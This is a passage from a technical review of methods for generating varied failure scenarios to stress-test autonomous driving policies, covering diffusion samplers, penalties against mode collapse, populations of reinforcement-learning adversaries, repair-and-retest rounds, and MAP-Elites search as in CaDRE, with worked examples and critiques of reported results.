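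Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) needs no gradients from the simulator. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains a diffusion model that takes a desired distance from failure as input:

1. The program simulates ordinary disturbances and ranks them by how close they came to a failure.
2. It sets a threshold so that, in most of the experiments, the closest half of the new samples fall below it.
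3. It trains the model on all samples so far that fall below the threshold.
4. It asks the model for disturbances that come even closer, simulates them, and returns to step 2 until the threshold reaches an actual failure.

Keeping the earlier samples helps the model retain kinds of failure that are missing from the latest batch. In a test with a simulated lunar lander, which can drift off its landing pad to the left or right, DiFS covered 88 percent of a reference set of failures. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning covered 3 percent with the same number of simulations. But it produced failures in 91 percent of its attempts, compared with 67 percent for DiFS, because it had learned one reliable failure.

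The driving experiment is less informative about variety because the researchers found no separate groups of disturbances in it, which left only one kind of attack to find. The experiment involved one other car at a junction and disturbed only the ego vehicle's measurements of that car. DiFS again matched the reference failures better than the alternatives.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion sampler with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples. In one junction scenario, the cross-entropy method oversampled a relatively rare failure mode and undersampled two other regions. The diffusion sampler matched the true distribution better, with a density score of 0.89 against 0.64, but covering less reliable attacks lowered its failure rate.

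One kind of failure can dominate even a sampler. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model on four junction scenarios. Failures were much more frequent when the other car came from the north, and those examples soon dominated the training data. Giving each scenario its own quota or model would prevent this. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and DiFS to commercial driving software and found failures with both, but lists preventing mode collapse as future work.

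Sampling in proportion to likelihood also produces few examples of rare failure modes. If a mode accounts for one thousandth of the failure probability, even a perfect sampler will miss it in 37 percent of runs that return 1,000 failures. This method is suitable for estimating risk, but a tester who wants to find as many modes as possible still needs something that favours the rare ones, such as a novelty bonus.

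### Whether fine-tuning brings the collapse back

A generator of varied behavior can lose that variety when reinforcement learning turns it into an adversary. Longhini and colleagues tested for this loss in robots. In a task called Avoid, a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations reliably completed 20 of 24 possible routes. After fine-tuning with each of four standard methods, it completed between 1 and 6 on average. The success rate didn't reveal this loss because almost every attempt still succeeded. Longhini and colleagues suggest that shorter routes were more rewarding. An adversary could lose variety in the same way if its attacks take different amounts of time.

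Their remedy adds a skill code z to the policy and trains a second network to guess the code from the states that the robot visits. The extra reward at each step is

λ(log q(z|s) − log p(z)),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the network gives to the correct code, p(z) is the code's overall probability, and λ is a weight. With four equally common codes, guessing at chance level earns 0 and certainty earns 1.39λ. The policy earns the bonus only if different codes lead to visibly different behaviour, so varied actions that end in the same movement don't count. Training uses this reward alone at first and adds the task reward later, so that the policy can separate its strategies before the task reward begins to favour one.

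With this reward, the policies kept 7 to 10 of the 24 routes in Avoid, a clear improvement but still at most half of the original 20. On a walking robot with four possible goals, one fine-tuning method kept only one goal. Adding an entropy bonus or random network distillation, a form of curiosity bonus, made no difference, while the skill reward raised the average to 3.7 goals. In a lifting task, however, one method still kept only one of two strategies even with the skill reward.

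The results may carry over only partly to driving. A robot's demonstrations contain the strategies worth preserving, but a traffic model learns mostly from ordinary driving. Its training data may show cars passing on both sides but include few cut-ins that cause a crash. Preserving the model's variety gives the adversary more attacks to develop, but does not guarantee that any will work.

Xiao and colleagues chose eight Gaussians for CARS because the model used them fairly evenly, with a normalized entropy of 0.82. They measured this before fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning, so CARS does not show whether the model still uses them evenly afterwards. A tester can check by drawing the same number of scenarios before and after fine-tuning and grouping both sets by manoeuvre. The original model will rarely cause a crash, so the comparison should include close approaches as well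 as failures.

### Anchoring the adversary to the original model

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model, R is the reward and β is the weight of a reverse-KL penalty, the best possible policy is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* analyzes this for a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, any policy that always succeeds is equally good, whether it produces one solution or all of them. With a small penalty, the optimal policy is close to the original model restricted to its successes. If the original model describes ordinary traffic accurately and a crash counts as success, this restricted model is the distribution of failures that DiFS is designed to sample.

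The weight β has to suit the original failure rate. If 2 in 10,000 ordinary episodes end in a failure, as in the DiFS junction test, the optimum for β = 0.2 produces failures in only 3 percent of episodes, compared with 90 percent for β = 0.093. A tester can therefore estimate the original failure rate and then choose β to get the failure rate they want.

A policy that cannot represent this optimum may still collapse. The paper shows this with sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. The model picks the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent all nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 on just one. Fitting the same model with a forward divergence kept much more variety, but only 39 percent of its sequences were valid, up from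 35 percent before training. The single Gaussian meant to cover both sides of the ego vehicle has the same problem.

An anchor also preserves the original model's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two solutions with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the original model, whatever the value of β. If passing on the right is 100 times rarer than passing on the left in ordinary traffic, it stays 100 times rarer among the attacks. They correct this by raising the reward of good but rare solutions just enough to cancel the difference. In this example, with β = 0.1, the rarer attack needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46. The method increased variety in language and chemistry models without lowering quality. In driving, it would also promote contrived behaviour, so a tester should add the extra reward only to valid failures.

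Changing the direction of the penalty may help, but the evidence is mixed. In language-model experiments, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a forward-KL penalty kept several styles of solution, while a reverse-KL penalty left only one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training on a reward plus a forward-KL penalty does not minimize a forward divergence overall and can still collapse. The forward penalty works like rehearsing examples from the original model. For an adversary, most of those examples would be ordinary driving, so rehearsing them might not preserve its attacks.

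Replaying failures found during the search is more direct. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares this kind of replay with a KL anchor on language-model tasks. On PantryPlan, where the original model's outputs were already varied, a strong anchor had a diversity score of 0.93 against 0.56 for replay, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same anchor had somewhat more diversity than replay but solved only 21 percent of problems, against 82 percent. An adversary's archive already contains the examples to replay, and the tester can draw them equally from each failure mode so that the most common crash does not dominate.

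## Training several adversaries, together or in turn

An adversary that collapses still finds one failure mode, so a group of adversaries can find several if they collapse onto different ones. The tester can train them together against the same driving policy, or engineers can repair the policy after each exploit and train a new adversary against the repaired version.

### What ten independent runs find

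The simplest group is a set of independent training runs with different random seeds. Suppose each run converges on mode A with a probability of 0.80, on B with 0.15 and on C with 0.05. The chance that n runs all miss a mode with probability p is (1 − p)^n, so the average number of different modes they find is

Σ (1 − (1 − p)^n).

For ten runs, this is

(1 − 0.20^10) + (1 − 0.85^10) + (1 − 0.95^10) = 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 2.20.

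| Runs | Chance of finding B | Chance of finding C | Modes found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 2.6 |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% | 2.9 |

The second run adds 0.34 modes on average, and the tenth adds only 0.07. A 95 percent chance of finding C takes 59 runs.

Evening out the probabilities helps more than adding runs. If each run were equally likely to converge on A, B or C, ten runs would find 2.95 modes on average, slightly more than 50 runs do with the original probabilities. Researchers therefore try to push the adversaries towards different attacks.

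### Ways of pushing adversaries apart

Adversaries that start from different initial weights can still converge on the same attack, because nothing keeps them apart during training. In Chen and colleagues' lane-change study, each adversary settles into an attack close to its starting point, and training stops once an adversary earns more than a set reward in one episode.

Chen and colleagues counted the kinds of attack they had by comparing the traffic situations that each adversary produced. Their program starts a new group whenever an adversary's situations differ from every existing group's average by more than a threshold. The number of groups depends partly on this threshold, which they set by rule of thumb. The method groups whole adversaries, so one that uses two kinds of attack still counts only once.

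Stein variational policy gradient adds a repulsion term to the training of a whole population. If θᵢ stands for the network weights of adversary i, and all weights are equally plausible beforehand, each update is proportional to

Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)·[∇J(θⱼ)/α + (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ)].

Here k = exp(−‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²/h) measures how similar two adversaries are, h sets the range of the repulsion, and α is a temperature. The first term in the brackets moves an adversary towards higher reward, using what similar adversaries have learned as well as its own experience, and the second term moves it away from those adversaries. With one weight per adversary and h = 1, the repulsion is 0.20 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at 0.7 and less than 0.001 at 3. Two adversaries with identical weights don't repel each other, so the adversaries have to start with different weights.

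The temperature matters here as it does for an entropy bonus. In the earlier example, where attack A has a reward of 1.0 and attack B has a reward of 0.9, a temperature of 0.05 would in theory put about one adversary in ten on B, if both attacks occupy equally large regions of weight space. But two adversaries can be far apart in weight space and still cause the same crash. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the adversary does. Measuring the similarity of adversaries by the failures they cause would avoid this problem.

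The skill reward from robot fine-tuning can also discourage adversaries from using the same attack. The classifier then identifies the adversary instead of a code within one network. If two adversaries both use attack A, the classifier can do no better than chance, and neither adversary gets a bonus. If one switches to B, it gains up to 0.69λ, where λ is the weight of the bonus, and loses 0.1 in ordinary reward, so switching can increase its total reward once λ exceeds about 0.14.

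*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) argues that such a reward does not target the driving policy's weaknesses. An adversary could earn it by keeping to a particular lane before an otherwise identical crash. A tester can reduce this problem by giving the classifier only the descriptors of valid failures.

The paper's own method uses a single policy to control the vehicles, with no separate adversaries, and concentrates training on situations where that policy is uncertain. When the researchers ranked situations by uncertainty and divided them into ten groups, the combined failure rate varied by a factor of 14.8 across the groups. Uncertainty is a useful guide to failures, but a search that relies on it may miss situations where the policy is confident and wrong.

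### Different rewards for different adversaries

The most direct recent evidence on variety in driving failures comes from training adversaries with separate rewards. Qiu and colleagues ask a language model to describe several accident types and write a reward function for each, then train one adversary per type in parallel. An adversary can also get the reward meant for left-lane-change crashes by causing right-lane-change crashes or cutting in recklessly, so they add a correction based on pairs of crashes.

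Each pair contains one crash of the intended type that is the driving policy's fault, and one that is of a different type or is not the policy's fault. A second reward model learns to give the first crash a higher total score, and training penalizes the adversary for crashes that this model identifies as the wrong type. Many of the second crashes come from the other adversaries, so each adversary's training discourages attacks that the others use.

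Qiu and colleagues tested three driving policies against two or three adversarial vehicles on a simulated highway and a roundabout. They found more accident types than VDARS, an earlier method with a bonus for novel failures. The comparison covers only left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end crashes, so the highest possible count is three. The score also weights each type after the first by how often it occurs, so a type that makes up 10 percent of the relevant failures adds 0.1 rather than 1.

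Separate rewards can also extend the search beyond collisions. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) trained one adversary to cause collisions and another to force cars off the road, for 101 episodes each. The off-road adversary's reward settled about halfway through training, while the collision adversary's reward fluctuated throughout. Splitting the simulation budget equally can therefore leave one adversary only partly trained, and if that adversary finds no failures, this is only weak evidence that the driving policy is robust.

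### Populations that make a policy more robust

Most experiments with groups of adversaries aim to improve a policy and measure how well it performs afterwards. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walking robots against a group of adversaries that disturb the robot's control signals by up to a quarter of their maximum. The program picks one adversary at random at the start of each episode. The robot and all the adversaries keep learning, and an adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

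Vinitsky and colleagues explain the idea with a robot that walks east in a side wind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, another can exploit that lean by blowing from the south. No term in the training objective rewards the adversaries for differing, so any variety comes from their random initial weights and noisy updates.

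The table gives the average reward in tests where friction differed between parts of the robot's body. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

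Three adversaries were better than one for every robot, though only slightly for the ant. For the hopper, the researchers tried populations of up to 11, and performance peaked at three. The total number of simulation steps stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population had less training.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested robots against adversaries from other training runs. A robot trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while robots trained against three adversaries coped with the unfamiliar ones. Separate runs can therefore produce attacks different enough to defeat a robot trained against only one adversary, but the study did not count how many kinds of attack there were. The researchers leave open whether a population helps because its adversaries vary or simply because it is more likely to contain a strong one.

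A tester could adapt the swap to check whether adversaries exploit separate weaknesses. If retraining the driving policy against one adversary also stops another, the two probably exploit the same weakness. This test works only if the retrained policy still drives normally, because a policy that drives very slowly can avoid almost any attack.

### Ensembles in the car-following experiment

Kuutti and colleagues' method, ARC, applies the same idea to a car that follows an adversary on a highway. The adversaries learn to lower a shared loss, and the follower learns to raise it. Each adversary has its own copy of the simulation, and the follower learns from all of them at once. To keep crashes avoidable, ARC limits each adversary to speeds of 12 to 30 m/s and braking of at most 6 m/s².

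The table adds the other ensemble sizes to the results given earlier. The collisions are again those caused by five newly trained adversaries.

| Adversaries in training | Training episodes for each | Collisions in 2,500 test episodes | Episodes before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original follower) | – | 800 | 245 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,150 | 16 |
| 5 | 500 | 456 | 538 |
| 10 | 250 | 224 | 532 |
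| 25 | 100 | 78 | 1,146 |
| 50 | 50 | 320 | 775 |

The best ensemble reduced collisions by 90 percent, but 50 adversaries did worse than 25. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that 50 episodes per adversary were too few for the follower to learn from. The best ensemble size therefore depends on the total number of training episodes, so 25 is not a general recommendation.

These results are good evidence that an ensemble makes this follower more robust, but they do not show that 25 adversaries found more failure modes than five, because Kuutti and colleagues did not group the attacks by failure mode. They trained only five adversaries before the joint training began, so several adversaries in the larger ensembles may have started from the same weights. All the adversaries may also have exploited the follower's poor response to distance, the flaw behind both attacks in the earlier car-following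 experiment. The 78 remaining collisions could belong to one mode or several.

### Repairing the policy and attacking again

When adversaries train in turn, each repair should force the next adversary to find a different attack. A round has four steps:

1. Train an adversary against the current driving policy.
2. Group its valid failures and store them with the adversary.
3. Repair or retrain the driving policy.
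4. Test the new policy against the stored failures and adversaries, then start the next round.

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) describes one round of training and repair on a two-lane highway. The adversary starts as a copy of the driving policy under test, so it can already drive. It earns reward for driving well, approaching the ego vehicle and causing a collision. The episode ends if the ego vehicle overtakes the adversary, so the adversary cannot hit it from behind.

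The trained adversaries caused a collision in 95 percent of test episodes on average, compared with 39 percent for a car that chose its actions at random. Doreste and colleagues show two kinds of crash. In one, both cars change lanes at the same time and the ego vehicle runs into the adversary. In the other, the adversary moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The paper gives the starting gap as 0.5 to 2 metres. If that unit is right, a competent driver probably could not have avoided some of these crashes. The study relies on the reward to discourage invalid failures and does not check for them.

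Doreste and colleagues then retrained the driving policy ten times against the most successful adversary, whose weights they kept fixed. All ten retrained policies avoided every collision in testing by slowing to 20 m/s, the lowest speed in the simulation, whereas the original policy had quickly accelerated to 30 m/s. Because the car ahead cannot drive below 20 m/s either, the ego vehicle never catches up with it. On a real road, where the car ahead can stop, driving at a steady 20 m/s would not prevent a collision.

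The ARC follower that was retrained against one fixed adversary became similarly overcautious. Doreste and colleagues suggest reducing the collision penalty to encourage faster driving, though this would allow occasional crashes. They did not train a new adversary against the retrained policy, so their zero collision rate shows only that the old attack no longer worked.

### Updating the adversary as the policy improves

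*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026) presents ADV-0, a method that alternates between updating the adversary and updating the driving policy throughout training. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates similarly for left turns across oncoming traffic, so that the policy does not overfit to fixed attacks.

The ADV-0 adversary is a traffic model trained on recorded driving. It generates several paths for another vehicle, and the program estimates how much reward the driving policy would earn against each one. To reduce the number of simulations, the program bases this estimate on a comparison between the path and the ego vehicle's recent drives in the same scene. Training then compares the paths in pairs and makes the more harmful path in each pair more probable. It uses a pair only if the paths are more than 2 metres apart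 and their estimated rewards differ by more than 5. A penalty keeps the adversary close to the original traffic model.

Because the adversary lowers the driving policy's whole reward, it can gain from delays and departures from the route as well as crashes. The researchers compared three ways of choosing attacks from the same set of proposed paths:

| Choice of attack | Collisions | Other failures |
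|---|---|---|
| At random from the traffic model | 31% | 7% |
| By estimated collision only | 57% | 8% |
| By lowest estimated total reward | 51% | 21% |

Targeting the whole reward produced slightly fewer collisions but more than twice as many other failures. Some of those other failures may not be valid. In one example, the adversary cuts across the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle leaves the centre of its lane to avoid a crash, then stops making progress. Leaving the lane centre may have been the right decision, so a tester would need to check whether a competent driver could have continued safely.

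The clearest evidence for updating the adversary comes from an experiment with five seeds and one learning algorithm. The experiment includes an adversary that learned from the initial driving policy's weaknesses and then stayed fixed. This adversary had the same training budget as the one in ADV-0.

| Traffic used to train the driving policy | Crash rate | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
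| Recorded traffic | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| Fixed adversary | 37.8% | 71.8% |
| Adversary updated throughout | 25.5% | 74.3% |

The policy crashed more often after training against the fixed adversary than after training in recorded traffic, and less often after training against the updated adversary. Training against the updated adversary also helped the policy complete more of its route, so it did not avoid crashes simply by stopping. Averaged over six learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 still crashed in 28.9 percent of tests against ADV-0's attacks, compared with 15.9 percent in recorded traffic.

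The updates also made the attacks more unusual, raising the share of scenarios in rare groups of vehicle paths from 14 to 25 percent. This suggests a wider search, but the groups describe traffic, not the driving policy's faults, so the increase does not show how many more failure modes the search found.

### When an old weakness returns

Adversaries trained in turn can repeat earlier failures. Suppose the first adversary cuts in from the left, and the retrained policy learns to move right whenever a car comes alongside. The second adversary then cuts in from the right. If engineers retrain the policy only against that attack, it may learn to move left instead, and the third adversary can cut in from the left again. The three adversaries would then have found only two failure modes.

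Vinitsky and colleagues trace this problem to work on games similar to rock-paper-scissors, where play can cycle forever if each player always switches to the best reply to the other's current strategy. The ADV-0 paper proves that its alternating training converges in an idealized version of the game, where the penalty keeps several attacks in use instead of only the best one. The proof assumes that each player finds its exact optimum in every round, but neural networks trained for a limited time do not.

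A driving policy can also lose abilities without any cycle. Kuutti and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents retrained against an adversary forgot how to play against normal opponents, and new adversaries then found new weaknesses in them. Engineers should therefore test every repaired policy in ordinary traffic and against all earlier adversaries. Including those adversaries in retraining makes the policy less likely to forget how to handle them.

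A small change in the ego vehicle's speed can make a recorded attack miss, so replaying old recordings isn't enough to test a repair. The stored adversary can react to such changes, but it learned to exploit the old policy and may fail against the repaired one even if the weakness remains. A stricter test is to train each old adversary for a while against the repaired policy. If it soon succeeds again with a similar attack, the repair was superficial.

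When a repaired policy fails in a new way, the original policy should also be tested in the same scenario. If the original fails too, the weakness was there from the start, and the adversary had missed it because an easier attack worked. If the original doesn't fail, the repair may have created the weakness, but a single scenario is weak evidence of this because the adversary trained against the repaired policy.

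### What the two arrangements cost

Adversaries that train together can run on separate machines, so ten runs can take little longer than one, but rounds of training an adversary and then retraining the driving policy have to run in sequence. Doreste and colleagues used 2,000 episodes to train each adversary and 2,000 to retrain the policy. At those rates, ten parallel adversaries need 20,000 episodes and ten rounds need 40,000. Testing each repaired policy for 200 episodes against every adversary stored so far would add 11,000 more.

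Training in rounds can still take fewer episodes to find rare modes. In the example with modes A, B and C, a 95 percent chance of finding all three takes 59 independent runs, or 118,000 episodes. If every repair removed exactly one mode and created no others, three adversaries trained in turn would find all three in 10,000 episodes, including the two repairs between them. Real repairs don't reliably meet those conditions, and engineers also need time to locate the fault in modular driving software.

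*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* reports that the computation needed for a population grows in proportion to its size, while Vinitsky and colleagues report no extra running time. The difference depends on how much training each adversary gets. Vinitsky and colleagues divided a fixed number of steps among their adversaries and processed them in batches, although they ran out of memory at 11 adversaries. Giving every adversary a full training run multiplies the number of simulations, which usually take up the largest share of computation in driving tests.

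Updating one adversary continuously takes less computing time than training a new one each round. On the same hardware, ADV-0 ran a million training steps in 5.9 hours with adversary updates and 4.5 hours without them. It saves much of the time by estimating rewards instead of simulating every proposed path. In a test with 32 proposed paths per scene, the estimate identified the most harmful path 61 percent of the time.

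If the driving policy has to stay fixed, as in an independent assessment, only parallel training is possible, and separate rewards are the best-supported way to make the adversaries differ. Developers who can change the policy can combine the two arrangements by training a few adversaries in each round. With the probabilities in the example, three adversaries find an average of 1.5 modes in the first round, so one round of retraining can sometimes repair two weaknesses.

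## Searching for the worst crash in every cell of a grid

Training several adversaries can produce different attacks, but some adversaries may still find the same one. Quality-diversity search keeps its scenarios varied by storing them in a grid. The tester chooses the descriptors that define the grid, such as impact time and impact angle, and the search looks for the highest-scoring scenario in every cell. A new crash competes only with the crash already in its cell, so even a very successful attack can't replace crashes in other cells.

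Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known version, MAP-Elites. Applied to driving, it works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a score and the descriptors, and divides each descriptor into ranges.
2. The program simulates some random scenarios and puts each one in its cell.
3. It picks a stored scenario at random, makes a copy with small random changes, and simulates the copy.
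4. It stores the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the scenario there. Otherwise it discards the copy. It then returns to step 3 until the simulation budget runs out.

The program can't simply aim for an empty cell, because it has to simulate a scenario to learn which cell the scenario belongs to.

### A few steps on a small grid

Suppose the grid has three ranges of impact time and three of impact angle, and the score is the impact speed in m/s. The archive starts with two random scenarios, a side impact at 4 m/s after 3 seconds and a rear impact at 6 m/s after 12 seconds.

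| Step | Scenario copied | Result | What happens | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side, 3 s, 4 m/s | Side, 4 s, 7 m/s | Replaces the original | 13 |
| 2 | Side, 4 s, 7 m/s | Front, 6 s, 3 m/s | Fills an empty cell | 16 |
| 3 | Rear, 12 s, 6 m/s | Rear, 11 s, 5 m/s | Discarded | 16 |
| 4 | Front, 6 s, 3 m/s | Front, 2 s, 9 m/s | Fills an empty cell | 25 |

The archive now holds four crashes:

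| Impact time | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 s | 9 | 7 | – |
| 5–10 s | 3 | – | – |
| 10–15 s | – | – | 6 |

The crash stored in step 2 was milder than anything else in the archive. A search for the single worst crash would have discarded it, but a changed copy of it became the worst crash so far. Mouret and Clune found that, in a task with small neural networks, stored solutions often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid.

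### The QD score

The usual measure of such an archive is the QD score, which adds up the scores in all filled cells and counts empty cells as zero. It dates from 2015, and *Quality Diversity* (2016) uses it to compare searches for ways through a maze. In the example, it is 9 + 7 + 3 + 6 = 25. It also equals

number of cells × coverage × mean score of the filled cells,

which here is 9 × 4/9 × 6.25. A single crash at 25 m/s would have the same QD score as these four crashes, so a tester should report coverage and mean score as well.

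For the QD score, each scenario's score must not be negative. The adaptive stress testing reward is never above zero, so filling another cell could only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this, but the size of the constant then determines how much filling a new cell counts relative to finding a better crash in an old one. The QD score also depends on where the cell boundaries lie. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose a continuous version that needs no grid.

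### How CaDRE changes recorded traffic

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to three 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. The scenes are an unprotected turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. Each search changes the path of one vehicle near the ego vehicle. The program infers the vehicle's steering and acceleration from its recorded path, then changes both at every time step, the steering by up to 22.5° and the acceleration by up to 2 (presumably in m/s²). The vehicle's starting position and speed stay as recorded.

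A scenario scores 1 if the changed vehicle hits the ego vehicle and 0 if it hits another vehicle. If it hits nothing, it scores exp(−d), where d is its smallest distance from the ego vehicle in metres. The grid has three descriptors:

- the average size of the steering change up to the impact
- the time of the impact, as a share of the scene's length
- the angle of the impact, measured from the front of the ego vehicle.

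If there is no collision, the program uses the moment of closest approach instead. The descriptors have 10, 20 and 20 ranges, which gives 4,000 cells.

Every collision scores 1, so the first crash found in a cell is never replaced by a worse one. CaDRE therefore looks for any crash in each cell rather than the worst one. A tester who wants the worst crash would need to include impact speed in the score.

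CaDRE searches with CMA-ME, an algorithm from *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019), rather than making purely random changes to stored scenarios. The program draws a batch of scenarios from a Gaussian distribution and ranks those that improved the archive. It puts scenarios that filled an empty cell first, then those that beat a cell's occupant, ordered by how much they improved on it. The program then shifts the distribution towards the highest-ranked scenarios. The distribution's covariance records which changes work well together, such as braking while steering left. If no scenario in a batch improves the archive, the program restarts from a stored scenario.

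CMA-ME restarts from a stored scenario chosen uniformly at random. Huang and colleagues favour scenarios next to empty cells by choosing each scenario with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the share of neighbouring cells that are empty and τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.2, a scenario with 80 percent empty neighbours is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with 20 percent.

### CaDRE's results

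Huang and colleagues compared CaDRE with five other methods, using the same number of simulated scenarios for each. CMA-ES adapts a Gaussian in a similar way but searches for a single best scenario. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, run here with 36 copies learning in parallel. Stein variational policy gradient adds the repulsion term described earlier. GOOSE edits a vehicle's path towards a specified goal. Each figure is an average over five vehicles in the scene.

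| Method | Coverage, turn | Mean score, turn | QD score, turn | Coverage, lane change | Coverage, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.140 | 0.499 | 285 | 0.162 | 0.188 |
| CMA-ES | 0.182 | 0.672 | 489 | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| REINFORCE | 0.210 | 0.649 | 551 | 0.243 | 0.286 |
| Stein variational policy gradient | 0.219 | 0.607 | 553 | 0.265 | 0.290 |
| GOOSE | 0.279 | 0.368 | 429 | 0.257 | 0.141 |
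| CaDRE | 0.565 | 0.829 | 1,884 | 0.541 | 0.542 |

The paper reports that CaDRE had 158 percent more coverage on the turn than the "best-performing" baseline, Stein variational policy gradient, which had the highest QD score of the five baselines. GOOSE had the highest coverage of the five, and CaDRE's lead over it is 103 percent. When CaDRE is compared with the highest-coverage baseline in the other two scenes, its lead is 104 percent on the lane change (the paper reports 122.6 percent) and 87 percent on the U-turn (the paper reports 89.5 percent). CaDRE therefore filled about twice as many cells as the highest-coverage baseline in all three scenes.

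A filled cell may contain only a near miss. Each crash adds 1 to the QD score, so the number of cells with a crash cannot exceed the score. On the turn, GOOSE filled about 1,116 cells, but at most 429 contained crashes. If the score uses the distance between the vehicles' centres, as its formula suggests, a miss scores at most about 0.14, because the centres of two cars side by side are about 2 metres apart. On that assumption, CaDRE filled between about 1,820 and 1,880 cells with crashes, compared with 500 to 550 for Stein variational policy gradient, so its lead in crashes is larger than its lead in coverage.

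### Weaknesses of the comparison

CaDRE's higher coverage is unsurprising because it is designed to fill the same grid that Huang and colleagues use to score it, while most of the other methods are designed only to cause a collision. Descriptors that none of the methods used would give a more informative measure of variety.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of check on three tasks outside driving. On a simulated lunar lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells with failures than random testing. The descriptors were the lander's position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. But the final states of the failures from quality-diversity searches were up to 30 percent less spread out than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many places but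 then hit the same edge of the landscape. With a walking robot, MAP-Elites found 30 percent more failures than random testing, but these failures filled about the same number of cells.

Random search is also at a disadvantage because CaDRE's first descriptor is an average. Fontaine and colleagues show that when a descriptor averages many independent random numbers, nearly all random samples fall close to the middle of its range. If the steering change is random at each step and the impact comes after 50 steps, the average size of the change is between 9° and 13.5° in about 99 percent of scenarios, which is a fifth of the range from 0° to 22.5°. If the grid covers that whole range, random search can rarely reach more than a fifth of the cells, however easy the ego vehicle is to hit. Its coverage was 0.14 to 0.19. A fairer random search would first choose how strongly to steer in each scenario,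 then choose the change at each step to match.

The choice of descriptors can considerably change how much more of the grid MAP-Elites covers than random search. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, used MAP-Elites to find failures in a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. One descriptor was the distance between two bottles. When the second descriptor was the amount of noise in the person's commands, MAP-Elites covered 63.0 percent of the grid and random search covered 48.4 percent. When the second descriptor was an estimate of how rationally the person acted, MAP-Elites covered 62.8 percent and random search covered 22.3 percent.

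CaDRE's ego vehicle is also easy to hit. It follows its recorded path until another vehicle is within 5 metres and no more than 45° from straight ahead, then brakes at 7 m/s² and steers away. At that rate, a car can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less. The ego vehicle doesn't react to cars approaching from the side or from behind, so the three quarters of the angle range covering those directions can fill up with crashes in which the other car drives into it.

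Huang and colleagues don't check whether a competent driver could have avoided the crashes, and they ignore lanes and barriers. Their steering limits still allow physically impossible scenarios, because the vehicle model has no limit on tyre grip. At 25 m/s, a steering angle of 22.5° on a car with a 3-metre wheelbase would produce a sideways acceleration of 86 m/s², roughly ten times what ordinary tyres allow. A tester should apply the validity rules before a scenario enters the archive, because otherwise an invalid crash can occupy a cell and keep out a valid one with a lower score.

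The changed vehicle follows a fixed sequence of steering and acceleration commands and can't react to the ego vehicle, so the results don't show how much of the grid a reactive adversary could fill.

The averages are over five vehicles, not repeated runs with different random seeds, so the published variation reflects differences between the vehicles as well as chance. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large lead, but the lead is only in filling this particular grid against a very simple driver.

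Huang and colleagues believe they were the first to frame the generation of safety-critical driving scenarios as a quality-diversity problem, but the underlying algorithm, MAP-Elites, was already in use for driving tests. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used it to generate traffic-free roads whose shapes make a lane-keeping system leave its lane. They ran the tests in two simulators and recorded the average outcome in each cell, which shows how often similar roads cause a failure, as the worst test alone cannot.

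### Storing reactive adversaries in the cells

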